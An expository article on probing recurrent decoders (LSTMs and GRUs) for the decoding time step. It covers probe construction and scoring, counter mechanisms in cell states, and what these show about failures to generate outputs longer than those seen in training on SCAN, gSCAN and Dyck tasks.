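# Probing Recurrent Decoders for the Time Step, and What It Shows About Generating Past the Training Length

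## Recurrent decoders and the problem of longer outputs

A recurrent decoder is a neural network that produces a sequence one token at a time, where a token is a word, an action or any other symbol from a fixed list. It carries a fixed-size vector, called the hidden state, from each step to the next, and anything it retains about its earlier output has to fit in that vector. Translation systems of the mid-2010s worked this way, and newer Mamba-type language models also carry a fixed-size state.

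The time step, also called the decoding position, is the number of tokens the decoder has produced so far. A standard recurrent decoder does not receive this number as an input, but researchers can often predict it from the hidden state with a small auxiliary model called a probe. These decoders also tend to fail when the correct output is longer than any in their training data, and several research groups have asked whether the two observations are related.

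### How a decoder writes a sequence

Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, joined two recurrent networks. The encoder compresses the input into one fixed-length vector, and the decoder turns that vector into the output. Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, applied this arrangement to SCAN, a dataset of navigation commands. For example, the correct output for the command "jump left" is the two actions LTURN JUMP. The encoder reads "jump", then "left", and its last state becomes the summary vector *c*. The decoder starts from *c* and a start symbol, computes its first state, and converts that state into a probability for every possible action. If LTURN is the most probable, the decoder emits it and uses it as the next input. JUMP should then be the most probable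 action at the second step.

In symbols, the decoder's update is

$$s_t = g(s_{t-1},\, y_{t-1},\, c)$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $y_{t-1}$ the previous token and $g$ a learned function that stays the same at every step. The formula has no slot for $t$. If the state, the previous token and *c* are identical at the fifth step and at the fiftieth, the next state is identical too. With *c* fixed, any behaviour that depends on the step number itself has to come through the state.

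After outputting JUMP, the decoder still has to stop. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) ended every sentence with an end-of-sequence token, EOS, so that the model could assign probabilities to sequences of all lengths. At each step the decoder chooses between EOS and the ordinary tokens, and generation ends when it picks EOS.

A single summary vector is a tight fit for a long input. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, replaced it with a context vector that the decoder computes afresh at each step:

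$$c_t = \sum_j \alpha_{tj} h_j$$

In this method, called attention, $h_j$ is the encoder's state around input word $j$, and the weights $\alpha_{tj}$ are positive and sum to one. Their system, trained on sentences of up to 50 words, kept its translation quality on sentences of 50 words and more, while the fixed-vector system's quality fell steeply. But a small network computes the weights from $s_{t-1}$, so the decoder's state still has to record how far the output has got.

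### The LSTM and the GRU

Most of the experiments on time steps use one of two standard forms of $g$, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) or the gated recurrent unit (GRU). In both, $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, here a vector for the previous token, joined with the context vector in designs that include it in the input. The function $\sigma$ maps a number into the range 0 to 1, tanh maps it into −1 to 1, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Square brackets join two vectors end to end, and every $W$ and $b$ is learned in training.

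The LSTM carries two vectors, a hidden state $h_t$ and a cell state $c_t$ (the letter is conventional and has nothing to do with the context vector):

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f\,[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i\,[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o\,[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_o)$$
$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c\,[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_c)$$
$$c_t = f_t \circ c_{t-1} + i_t \circ \tilde{c}_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \circ \tanh(c_t)$$

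The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state to keep, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ to add, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the result to pass to the hidden state.

The GRU has only a hidden state:

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z\,[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_z)$$
$$r_t = \sigma(W_r\,[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_r)$$
$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh(W_h\,[x_t,\, r_t \circ h_{t-1}] + b_h)$$
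$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \circ \tilde{h}_t + z_t \circ h_{t-1}$$

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, compared the LSTM and the GRU and found that they differ in their ability to count. The LSTM's cell state is additive. If both gates are 1 and the candidate is 0.1 in some entry of the vector, that entry grows from 0 by 0.1 at each step, reaching 2.2 after 22 steps and 4.8 after 48, and it keeps growing for as long as the sequence does. The GRU's state is a weighted average of its old value and a number between −1 and 1, so it stays in that interval. With $z_t$ at 0.9 and the candidate at 1, an entry rises from 0 to 0.1 to 0.19 and then approaches 1 in ever smaller steps; between steps 47 and 48 it changes by about 0.0007. Weiss and colleagues conclude that a GRU can learn to count up to some bound that it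 met in training, but cannot keep an open-ended count.

The LSTM's advantage lies only in its cell state. To compute the hidden state, the LSTM applies tanh to the cell state, which maps the example's values of 2.2 and 4.8 to 0.976 and 0.9999, and then scales the results with the output gate. It therefore matters which of the two vectors a researcher examines.

### Training with the right answers, running without them

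Teacher forcing, the usual way to train a decoder, feeds it the correct previous token at each step, whatever it has just predicted. In use, the correct token isn't available, so the decoder is free-running, which means it takes its own last token as the next input. A small mistake then becomes part of the context for every later prediction. In *Professor Forcing*, Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016) compared the hidden states of the two modes in a recurrent network for synthesising voices. By step 500, the free-running states occupied a different region of the state space from the teacher-forced ones.

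Lake and Baroni fed back the correct token half of the time and the network's own output the other half, which gives the decoder some experience of its own mistakes. With or without this mixing, a free-running decoder has two problems once it passes its training length. Its errors have had longer to accumulate, and it is at step numbers that never occurred in training. Accuracy on whole sequences does not show which problem caused a failure.

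### Looking inside the hidden state

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from the states of a trained network, whose weights stay fixed. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes to study what each layer of a network contributes, and *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes early work that recovered grammatical properties from the states of a recurrent translation system. For the time step, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the state's entries plus a bias, $\hat{t} = w \cdot s_t + b$, and a good fit on unseen sequences means that the step is decodable. An MLP probe adds a nonlinear hidden layer and can pick up more complex encodings. Even if a probe can decode the step, the network may not use it. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a state can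 hold leftovers of earlier processing that no later computation uses.

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no target property. It finds the direction along which a large set of hidden states varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Plotting each state by its first two coordinates reduces a space of perhaps a hundred dimensions to two, and colouring the points by time step shows whether they are arranged by position. Barez and colleagues trace the method's use in this field to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 followed the states of a simple recurrent network through a sentence. Such a plot is more reliable when the two directions capture more of the variation. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, left the plots out for their German-to-English translation models because the two directions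 captured only 3 percent.

### Three test beds

Natural text is poorly suited to studying length because long sentences differ from short ones in many other ways. The central experiments instead use artificial tasks, where a rule determines which outputs are correct at any length.

SCAN pairs 20,910 English-like commands with action sequences. "Jump around right" means turning right and then jumping, four times, which makes eight actions, and "jump around right thrice" takes 24. The usual length split trains on the 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions and tests on the other 3,920, which need 24 to 48. The best network Lake and Baroni tried on a random split got 99.8 percent of unseen commands right, but the best one on the length split, a GRU with attention, got 20.8 percent.

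The test commands in that split differ from the training commands in more than length. Newman and colleagues noticed that about 80 percent of them contain the pattern "around left thrice" or "around right thrice", which no training command contains because the pattern alone takes 24 actions. They therefore added ten further splits with cut-offs between 24 and 40 actions. The short commands do carry enough information to work out the long ones. *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (2020) used a network that searches for the grammar behind the examples instead of writing actions one by one, and Newman and colleagues report that it scored 100 percent on the 22-action split.

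In gSCAN, short for grounded SCAN, the correct actions depend on a scene as well as on the command. Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*, place an agent and some coloured shapes on a grid. If the command is "walk to the small red circle", the agent faces east, and the circle is two columns east and one row south, the answer is walk, walk, turn right, walk. The length test uses a 12-by-12 grid, with training outputs of at most 15 actions and test outputs of up to 47. Every possible instruction appears in training, but only where it takes fewer actions, so the test avoids SCAN's problem of unseen command patterns. Their LSTM decoder, which attends to both the command and the grid, scored 94.98 percent on new examples within the training range. It scored 19.32 percent at 16 actions, 1.71 percent at 17, and less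 than 1 percent from 18 on. A slow build-up of errors can't easily explain such a steep fall one or two actions past the limit.

Dyck-(k,m) is a language of balanced brackets with *k* types of bracket and at most *m* open at once. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, define it through the depth at each point of the string,

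$$d(w_{1:t}) = \text{opening brackets so far} - \text{closing brackets so far},$$

which must never exceed *m*. The string ([()]) reaches depth 3, so it belongs to Dyck-(2,3) but not to Dyck-(2,2), while ([)] belongs to neither because its brackets cross. There is no input command here. The network continues a string, and at each point it has to know which brackets are still open and in what order. How long the string has already run makes no difference to which bracket may close next. Memory is not the obstacle either, since Hewitt and colleagues prove that an LSTM with $3m\lceil \log_2 k \rceil - m$ hidden units is enough for strings of any length. For two bracket types and depth 4 that comes to 8 units, and Newman and colleagues gave their networks 20. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, which leaves open whether training finds them.

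### Right content, right stopping place

Length extrapolation means producing correct output beyond the training length. Newman and colleagues divide it into producing the right content and ending at the right place. Given the command "walk thrice", a decoder that writes WALK WALK and then EOS has made no mistake in content but has stopped too soon, while one that writes WALK WALK JUMP and then EOS has the right length but the wrong content. Exact match, the standard score on SCAN and gSCAN, counts both as failures without distinguishing them.

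A length oracle separates stopping errors from content errors. The experimenter blocks EOS until the output has reached its correct length, then checks only the content. When Lake and Baroni did this on SCAN, the accuracy of their best model on the length split, a GRU, rose from 20.8 to 60.2 percent, so early stopping accounted for a large part of its errors. The two-layer LSTM that did best across all their experiments improved only from 13.8 to 23.6 percent. Even the GRU's accuracy under the oracle fell from about 96 percent on commands requiring 24 actions to 23 percent on those requiring 48, so supplying the stopping point at test time does not fix the content errors.

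It also does not undo the changes that learning to stop has made to the network. The network uses the same hidden state to score EOS and all the other tokens, and training adjusts that state for both purposes. If every training output ends within 22 actions, the step number helps predict when EOS is due, and a hidden state that encodes the step number for this purpose may also let it influence the choice of actions.

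Recurrent networks can work at lengths they were not trained on. *Extreme Length Generalization in a Compact Recurrent Architecture for One-Shot Exploration* (2026) reports training a small recurrent network to keep a running sum of digits modulo 10, on sequences of 5 to 20 digits. Six of ten training runs stayed at exactly 100 percent accuracy out to 100,000 times the training length, and the unsuccessful runs followed consistent wrong rules. This task is easier than decoding because each new digit comes from outside the network, so wrong answers are never fed back as input. The correct answer also depends only on the current total, not on how many digits have come before. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) studies the problem on harder rules, training models to follow 2 to 10 swaps among five objects and testing them on up to 80.

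SCAN requires a decoder to keep track of its progress. To carry out "turn left twice and walk around right thrice", the decoder must track how many turns it has already made, and a count of tokens can help with that within the training range. Newman and colleagues found that the hidden states of some LSTM decoders spread out by position in the sequence, a pattern they call length manifolds, and they attribute failures on longer strings to it. *Recursive Decoding* (Setzler, Howland and Phillips, 2022) makes a similar argument for gSCAN. These studies leave open whether holding the step number causes a decoder to fail beyond the training length, since the decoder might hold it harmlessly and fail for another reason, such as accumulated errors or an unfamiliar command pattern.

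## How a time-step probe is built and scored

A time-step probe takes only a few steps to build and test, but several choices affect the result. Published scores also use different scales, so a number that looks excellent on one can look poor on another.

### Where the method comes from

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio used linear probes on image-recognition networks. They compared the probes to thermometers because both can take readings at many points without disturbing what they measure. The probes predicted the same image classes as the network, but Alain and Bengio noted that any other set of labels would work.

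In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) used LSTM encoders to compress each Wikipedia sentence into one vector, then trained a classifier to predict from that vector which of eight length ranges the sentence belonged to. With large enough vectors, the classifier was right 82 to 87 percent of the time, compared with 20.1 percent for always guessing the most common range. In *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*, Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016) instead predicted the number of words read so far. They stored this number and the cell state each time their English-to-French encoder read a word, then fitted a linear regression from the state to the number.

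Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) described the general method for recurrent networks, which they called a "diagnostic classifier", in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*. The researcher works out what value a variable should have at each step, then trains a model to predict those values from the hidden states. Their experiments used arithmetic expressions, but they also gave sentence length as an example of a suitable variable. Earlier researchers had found length-tracking cells by plotting cells one at a time. A diagnostic classifier also detects a count spread over many cells. A time-step probe applies the same method to a decoder, where the variable is the number of tokens written so far instead of the number of words read.

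### Recording the states

The researcher freezes the decoder's weights, runs it on a set of inputs, and stores a pair $(s_t, t)$ at every step, where $s_t$ is the state from which the decoder chooses its $t$-th token. A SCAN command that needs 22 actions yields 22 pairs. The probe is fitted to these stored pairs, so fitting it cannot change the decoder. Labelling each state $t-1$, the number of tokens already written, would only lower the probe's bias by one.

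To probe an LSTM, the researcher has to choose a layer and either its hidden state or its cell state. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) compared these options in a two-layer language model for a different property, whether a sentence's verb should be singular or plural. On sentences where the model assigned the right verb form a higher probability, probe accuracy was 0.74 for the hidden state and 0.76 for the cell state in the first layer, and 0.90 and 0.91 in the second. The layer mattered far more than the choice of state, but this may not hold for the time step, because the tanh between cell and hidden state compresses a growing count while easily preserving a two-way distinction. Shi and colleagues predicted length slightly more accurately from the first layer, so the second is not always better.

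The decoder can be run teacher-forced or free-running. Its state depends only on its input and the tokens it has received, so feeding its own output back to it reproduces the original states. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) rely on the same property in transformers in *How Much is Left?*, where they collect the states by re-reading each finished answer in a single pass. Teacher-forced and free-running states are therefore identical up to the decoder's first mistake. Within the training length a good decoder makes few mistakes, so the choice hardly matters. Beyond that length mistakes are common, and the separation that Lamb and colleagues observed between the two kinds of states becomes a practical problem, because a probe fitted to one kind may be inaccurate on the other. Free running also produces fewer late states, because a decoder that stops too early has no states after its EOS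 unless the experimenter blocks that token.

### Splitting by sequence

The pairs must then be split into a set for fitting the probe and a set for testing it. All the states from a sequence should go in the same set, because splitting them at random, state by state, makes the test too easy. If the state at step 11 is in the test set while steps 10 and 12 of the same sequence are in the fitting set, a flexible probe could infer its step from its resemblance to those two neighbours, yet might be useless on a new sequence. Adi and colleagues, who had one vector per sentence, used 150,000 sentences for fitting, 25,000 for choosing the classifier's settings and 25,000 for the final test.

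The risk of overfitting depends on how many weights the probe has per observation. Shi and colleagues fitted 1,000 weights to 143,379 observations and mention no separate test set. With that many independent observations, 1,000 columns of noise would explain only about 0.7 percent of the variance, so overfitting can't account for much of their result. A probe with thousands of weights fitted to a few hundred short sequences would be much more likely to overfit.

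### Linear and MLP probes

Given $n$ pairs $(s_i, t_i)$, least squares chooses the linear probe's weights $w$ and bias $b$ to minimise the total squared error:

$$(\hat w, \hat b) = \arg\min_{w,\,b} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (t_i - w \cdot s_i - b)^2$$

This problem has an exact solution. Let each row of a matrix $S$ be one state with a 1 appended, and let $\tau$ be the column of steps. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix} \hat w \\ \hat b \end{pmatrix} = (S^\top S)^{-1} S^\top \tau$$

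whenever the inverse exists. The result does not depend on a random starting point, and for a state with 100 entries the probe has 101 adjustable numbers.

An MLP probe inserts a hidden layer:

$$\hat t = w_2 \cdot \phi(W_1 s + b_1) + b_2$$

The function $\phi$ is a nonlinearity, commonly $\phi(a) = \max(0, a)$ applied to each entry, and gradient descent fits the weights by minimizing the same squared error. Setzler and colleagues used this two-layer form on gSCAN decoders, going from 100 entries to 50 and then to a single number, for a total of 5,101 parameters. They describe the probe as two linear layers and do not mention a nonlinearity between them. If there was none, the two layers reduce to a single weighted sum, and the probe could express only what a linear probe can.

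The nonlinearity matters when the state changes with the step in a regular way but not along a straight line. For example, the GRU entry from the previous section has the value $1 - 0.9^t$ after $t$ steps. Each step has a different value, so without noise the step can be recovered exactly. But the best straight line through the values for steps 1 to 48 explains only 73 percent of the variance in $t$, with a root-mean-square error of about 7 steps. An MLP probe can fit the curve. Adi and colleagues found another nonlinear code in the average of a sentence's word vectors. The norm of the average shrinks as the sentence gets longer, and a weighted sum of a vector's entries is a poor measure of its norm.

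Even an MLP probe can miss information that the network has. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained GRUs to repeat up to nine random tokens. Their smallest networks stored all the tokens along the same directions of the state and used magnitude to mark each token's position in the sequence. Linear and MLP probes failed to decode the whole sequence at once, while a probe that removed each token before reading the next was right about 98 percent of the time. The experiment probed for stored tokens rather than the time step, but it shows that a low score can result from the form of the probe.

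A more flexible probe has the opposite weakness, because it may compute the answer from other information in the state. Hupkes and colleagues therefore chose a linear model, so that the probe would read out what was there and leave complex computation to the network.

### Choosing what to predict

Both formulas treat the step as a quantity. A classification probe treats each step as a separate category and computes

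$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W s + b)$$

where $W$ has one row per step and softmax turns the results into probabilities that sum to one. This makes a linear probe less dependent on straight lines. In the GRU example, a linear classifier could in principle separate all 48 steps, because their values lie in order along one axis and it can assign each a small interval. In exchange, it treats a prediction of 11 for a true step of 12 as no better than a prediction of 40, and it has no category for a step that was missing from its fitting data. Grouping steps into ranges loses more detail. The longest range of Adi and colleagues runs from 34 to 70 words, so their accuracy figure reveals nothing about differences within it.

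The target can also be the number of steps remaining, $T - t$ for an output of total length $T$, instead of the number elapsed. Shi and colleagues trained an LSTM with four units to copy strings made from two letters. After encoding, one cell held approximately the negative of the string's length. It then rose by about 1 with each letter written and triggered EOS on reaching zero, so it counted down the letters remaining. A value of −3 means that three letters are left, whether the decoder has written four letters of a seven-letter string or one letter of a four-letter string.

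A probe for elapsed steps can get a positive score even if the decoder only counts down the steps remaining, since later steps tend to have fewer steps left. If output lengths are spread evenly from 1 to some maximum, a linear probe given only a perfect countdown explains 25 percent of the variance in the elapsed step. If all outputs have the same length, it explains 100 percent, so telling the two counts apart requires outputs of varied length. Scoring a probe for remaining steps also requires knowing where each output ends, so Merzouk and colleagues discard answers that hit their length limit before EOS.

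In work on length extrapolation, what a probe shows depends on whether its fitting data include steps beyond the decoder's training length. Suppose a decoder was trained on outputs of up to 15 actions. A probe fitted on steps 1 to 15 and tested on step 30 shows whether the decoder's code for the time step continues in the same form. A probe fitted on all steps shows whether late states can be told apart at all, even if their code has changed. Setzler and colleagues took their states from gSCAN's length test but do not state whether the fitting data included steps past 15.

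A network may change how it encodes information partway through a sequence. Giulianelli and colleagues fitted separate probes for grammatical number at each position in the sentence. On sentences that the model handled correctly, the probe fitted at the subject worked poorly on later words, though probes fitted at those words could still recover the number.

### Four scores

R-squared compares the probe's squared error with that of always guessing the mean step $\bar t$:

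$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (t_i - \hat t_i)^2}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}$$

A perfect probe scores 1, and guessing the mean scores 0. On test data, a probe that does worse than guessing the mean scores below 0. Shi and colleagues report 0.990 for the first layer of their encoder and 0.981 for the second.

The mean absolute error is the average distance from the truth, in steps:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i |t_i - \hat t_i|$$

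The share within 1, which Setzler and colleagues use, is the fraction of predictions that miss by at most one step:

$$A_1 = \frac{1}{n}\, \#\{\, i : |t_i - \hat t_i| \le 1 \,\}$$

Error reduction puts the mean absolute error in relation to that of the best constant guess:

$$\mathrm{ER} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MAE}_{\text{probe}}}{\mathrm{MAE}_{\text{constant}}}$$

The best constant guess is the median, because it minimises absolute error, just as the mean minimises squared error. Merzouk and colleagues report that their probe predicts the remaining length of a transformer's answers to school mathematics problems with a mean absolute error of 36.6 tokens. Always guessing the median gives an error of 70.2 tokens, so the probe's error is 48 percent lower. They also compared the probe with a stricter baseline, which estimates the total length once, before the answer begins, and then subtracts one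 per token. That baseline had an error of 44.0 tokens, so the states during the answer added information to the initial estimate.

### Converting one score into another

R-squared depends on how widely the steps are spread. If the steps are uniform on 1 to $N$, their variance is $(N^2 - 1)/12$, and the probe's typical (root-mean-square) error is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{(1 - R^2)\,\frac{N^2 - 1}{12}}$$

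*LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data* (Liu, Levy and colleagues, 2018) reports an R-squared of 0.998 for a probe of an LSTM that reads inputs of exactly 300 tokens. Because every input has the same length, the time steps are uniformly distributed, with a variance of about 7,500. The probe leaves 0.2 percent of that variance unexplained, or about 15, so its typical error is the square root of 15, about 3.9 steps.

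Calculating the other scores from there requires an assumption about how the errors are distributed. If they are normally distributed around zero, the mean absolute error is about $0.8\,\sigma$, and the share of errors within 1 step is $2\Phi(1/\sigma) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $\sigma = 3.9$, that share is 20 percent. The table compares this case with two probes on sequences of 15 steps, one with the same R-squared and one that always outputs 8.

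| Probe | R-squared | Typical error | MAE | Share within 1 | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 300, normal errors | 0.998 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 20% | 96% |
| N = 15, normal errors | 0.998 | 0.19 | 0.15 | nearly 100% | 96% |
| N = 15, always guesses 8 | 0 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 20% | 0% |

The probe on 300 steps and the constant guess on 15 have the same share of predictions within 1 step of the true one, although the probe's predictions contain a great deal of information about the step and the constant guess contains none. A constant guess away from the ends is within 1 of three of the $N$ steps, so its share is $3/N$, or 20 percent for 15 steps and 1 percent for 300. Setzler and colleagues' best result, 99.54 percent within 1, would correspond to an R-squared of about 0.99998 on 300 uniformly distributed steps with normal errors, but only about 0.993 on 15.

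If the researcher rounds predictions to whole steps before scoring, the 20 percent for the longer sequences rises to 30 percent, because any error below 1.5 then counts as within 1.

When outputs vary in length, the time steps are not uniformly distributed, because every output has a first step but only the longest outputs reach the highest step. Suppose output lengths are spread evenly from 1 to 15. The mean step is then 5.7 and the median is 5. The constant guess most often within 1 of the true step is 2, which is close enough for steps 1 to 3. These make up 35 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent under the uniform assumption. A probe that is within 1 step 30 percent of the time would therefore beat chance by the $3/N$ rule but do worse than always answering 2.

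## How the step number gets into the state

A standard recurrent decoder never receives the step number, so any record of it has to build up in the state as the decoder runs. Training can turn part of the state into a counter that changes by a fixed amount with every token. The state can also drift away from its starting point, so early and late states differ even without a counter. In decoders with attention, the average state at each step can also direct the decoder to the right place in the input. A probe can score well on any of these codes, but they behave differently once a sequence runs past the training length.

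### A counter in the cell state

Each entry of an LSTM's cell state follows the rule

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{c}_t$$

As in the earlier example, an entry grows by a constant $a$ at every step when the forget and input gates are both 1 and the candidate is $a$. Weiss and colleagues add that the count holds when the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, and resets when both gates are 0.

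Counting time steps is the simplest use of this mechanism because every token adds the same amount. For this entry, the weights on the token and the previous hidden state can all be zero, leaving only the biases. A bias of 10 sets a gate to $\sigma(10) = 0.99995$, and the candidate's bias sets the size of the step. Counting open brackets also requires nonzero weights on the token, because the candidate has to be positive for an opening bracket and negative for a closing one.

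The sigmoid function never quite reaches 1, so a real counter leaks. If the forget gate stays at some value $f$ below 1 and each step adds $a$, a count that starts from zero follows

$$c_t = a\,\frac{1 - f^t}{1 - f}$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $f = 0.99$, the count is 1.98 after 22 steps and 3.83 after 48, where an exact counter would have 2.2 and 4.8, and it can never pass 10. A linear probe fitted to these values over steps 1 to 48 still explains 99.6 percent of the variance in the step number, so a high score does not show that the counter is exact. The size of the increment also matters, because the count passes through tanh to reach the hidden state. An exact count that grows by only 0.01 per step reaches 0.48 after 48 steps, which tanh changes to 0.446, so a probe of the hidden state can still read it easily.

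A GRU has no room for a count that grows without limit. *Lightweight Gated Recurrent Unit Variants for Real-Time Channel Prediction* (2026) proves by induction that a state that starts at 0 never leaves the range from −1 to 1. To raise an entry by a fixed amount $\delta$, the GRU needs

$$(1 - z_t)(\tilde{h}_t - h_{t-1}) = \delta$$

at every step. Suppose that $\delta$ is 0.01 and the candidate is close to 1. Then $1 - z_t$ has to be 0.01 when the entry is at 0, 0.02 when it is at 0.5 and 0.1 when it is at 0.9, and after about 100 steps no setting works. Smaller steps make room for more of them, down to the smallest difference that the computer's number format can express. The GRU also has to hit each of these gate values precisely. An LSTM only has to push its gates towards an extreme, where the sigmoid is so flat that small errors in the weights make little difference.

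### How exactly trained networks count

Trained LSTMs count further than trained GRUs, though less exactly than the equations allow. Weiss and colleagues trained both to recognise strings of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's, with $n$ up to 100. The LSTM was correct up to $n = 256$. The GRU failed within the training range, accepting strings with one b too many once $n$ passed 38. Weiss and colleagues attribute the LSTM's eventual errors to gates that do not fully reach their extremes, and give the example of a counter that rises by 0.99 per a and falls by 0.98 per b. After 98 a's the counter is at 97.02, and it takes 99 b's to return to zero.

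In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) used balanced strings of a single bracket type, where the count of open brackets goes up and down many times. They trained networks of three units on strings of 2 to 50 brackets and tested them on strings of 52 to 100. Over ten runs, the median accuracy on the longer strings was 100 percent for the LSTM and 84.38 percent for the GRU. An LSTM with a single unit could also learn the task.

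In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) repeated the experiment with single-unit networks and added strings of 1,000 brackets, but none of their ten LSTMs got any of these strings entirely right. The LSTMs made their first error at position 917 on average, compared with 473 for the GRUs. On a string of 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, the LSTMs mostly failed shortly before the end, which means their counters returned to zero too early. A leak produces this kind of error. With a forget gate of 0.9999 and steps of equal size in both directions, the counter reaches zero after 476 closing brackets instead of 500. El-Naggar and colleagues found gates at their extremes in only a few networks.

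Longer training did not fix the problem, possibly in part because of the training objective. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) starts from an LSTM with hand-set weights that recognises $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's perfectly. These weights are not an optimum of the usual training objectives, but they become one when the objective also includes the length of the network's description, which favours simple, exact weights.

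Tracking the time step is easier for a decoder than counting brackets, because the step count only goes up and never has to return to exactly zero. A steady error of 1 percent per step therefore stretches the scale a little but keeps the steps in order.

Length counters also appear in networks whose task doesn't require them. Suzgun and colleagues trained eight-unit LSTMs on strings that mix six types of bracket. The networks only had to predict which brackets could come next, which depends on the depth of each bracket type and not on the length of the input. In one LSTM, six units followed the six depths. In some networks, other units counted the input's length. Training on EOS may well encourage a decoder to track length, but these networks had no EOS to predict.

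### Counting down to the end of a copied string

The copying experiment of Shi and colleagues shows most clearly how a counter works in a decoder. They trained a four-unit LSTM on 2,500 random strings of a's and b's, each at most nine letters long. One cell falls by about 1 for each letter the encoder reads, and can reach −6.99 after seven letters. It then rises back to zero as the decoder writes. The other cells mostly track the string's content. For example, one holds the number of b's minus the number of a's, plus 1 if the string ends in a.

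On new strings of up to 14 letters, the network occasionally confused an a with a b, but its output always had the right length. On much longer strings, the length could be slightly off. For example, a string of 28 b's came out as 27. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the cell not moving by exactly 1.

The two results together narrow down how large the mismatch must be. Let the cell fall by $r$ per letter read and rise by $w$ per letter written. After reading $n$ letters and writing $k$, it stands at $-rn + wk$, which is zero when

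$$k = \frac{r}{w}\,n = (1 - \varepsilon)\,n$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the relative difference between the two step sizes. Suppose that the decoder stops at the whole number nearest to this $k$, and that $\varepsilon$ is the same for all strings. To get 14 letters right, the accumulated error $14\varepsilon$ must stay below half a letter, so $\varepsilon$ is less than 3.6 percent. To turn 28 letters into 27, $28\varepsilon$ must exceed half a letter, so $\varepsilon$ is more than 1.8 percent. A mismatch of 2.5 percent, for example, adds up to 0.23 letters at length 9, 0.35 at length 14 and 0.7 at length 28. Stopping at a whole number hides the first two errors completely. If −6.99 is typical for seven letters, the reading step is about 0.9986, and most of the mismatch must come from the writing step being too large.

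Training therefore did little to make the two steps equal, because it did not penalize an error of a quarter of a letter at length 9. The counter still worked at lengths well beyond those in training. At 14 letters the cell had to start near −14, far outside the range it covered in training, and the decoder still stopped in the right place. A code that reaches new values on longer sequences does not necessarily fail as soon as it leaves the training range.

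### Counts spread over many units

In larger networks, several units together track length better than any single unit. Shi and colleagues also trained a translation model on 12 million English-French sentence pairs, with two LSTM layers of 1,000 units each. Their regression on all the cells in the second encoder layer predicts length with an R-squared of 0.981. The best single unit in that layer reaches 0.894. Adding the unit that best complements it raises the figure to 0.936, and a well-chosen set of seven units reaches 0.955.

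In the first layer, ten units chosen to complement one another reach 0.969 together, while the ten units with the highest individual scores reach only 0.868. The best individual units presumably carry much the same information, so adding more of them helps little.

All these figures describe the encoder. For the decoder, Shi and colleagues plot two of the length-tracking units while the model writes one sample sentence. The units change gradually, but the probability of EOS jumps from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$ and then to 0.998 at the end. They conclude that the units contribute to the decision to stop but don't form a simple switch. Their evidence for a counter in a translation decoder is therefore much weaker than in the copying task, where one cell visibly reaches zero at the end.

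*On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (2018) describes a count shared among units in a similar way, but on a much smaller scale, in LSTMs that had more units than their counting task required. Liu and colleagues found another distributed count in an LSTM that reads a sequence and then has to name the token in the middle. Unlike a decoder, this network gets all its inputs from outside and gives a single answer at the end, so the result shows that an LSTM can learn to count steps but not that a decoder will. Because every input was 300 tokens long, the network could solve the task by counting to the middle, storing that token and ignoring the rest. The best single neuron, out of 100, predicted the time step with an R-squared of 0.919, against 0.998 for the whole cell state. On a sample input, this neuron's activation rose in a straight line up to the target token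 and then fell to almost zero.

The neuron's R-squared of 0.919 is consistent with the plotted reset only if it mainly reflects the steps up to the target. A neuron that rises steadily for 150 steps and then stays at zero for the other 150 has an R-squared of only 0.2 over the whole sequence, because its value is the same at half of the steps. If the R-squared for the whole cell state covers all 300 steps, other neurons must have carried the step number after the reset.

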